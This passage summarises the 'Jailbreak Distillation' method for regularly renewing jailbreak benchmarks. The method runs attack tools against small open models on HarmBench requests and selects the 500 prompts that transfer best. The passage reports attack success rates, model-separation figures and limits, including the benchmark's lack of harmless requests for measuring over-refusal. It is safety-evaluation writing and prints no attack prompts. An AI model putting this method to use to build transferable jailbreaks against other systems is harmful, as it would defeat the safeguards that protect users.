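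Public benchmarks also become less useful as developers train on them and tune against them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose generating new ones regularly. They run existing attack tools against four small open models, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests, to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They then select 500, preferring those that work on the most models. Rerunning the process with new attack tools or models produces a new benchmark with little human work.

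On ten models not used in the selection, the chosen prompts had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the pool and 18.4% for the plain requests. However, prompts that work on almost every model are less useful for comparing models. The selected set clearly separated 71.1% of the pairs of models, while the random set separated 86.7%. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn was a compromise, with an ASR of 73.3% and 84.4% of pairs separated.

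The new versions also seem comparable with the old. When Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark without any of the first one's prompts, the two gave different results for which model was safer in only four of 45 pairs. But a new version that uses the same requests and attack tools tests a defense only on new variants. To test new tactics, the team must add attack methods that weren't used to build the defense. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure over-refusal. A team that updates its attacks therefore also needs to update the harmless requests that resemble them.
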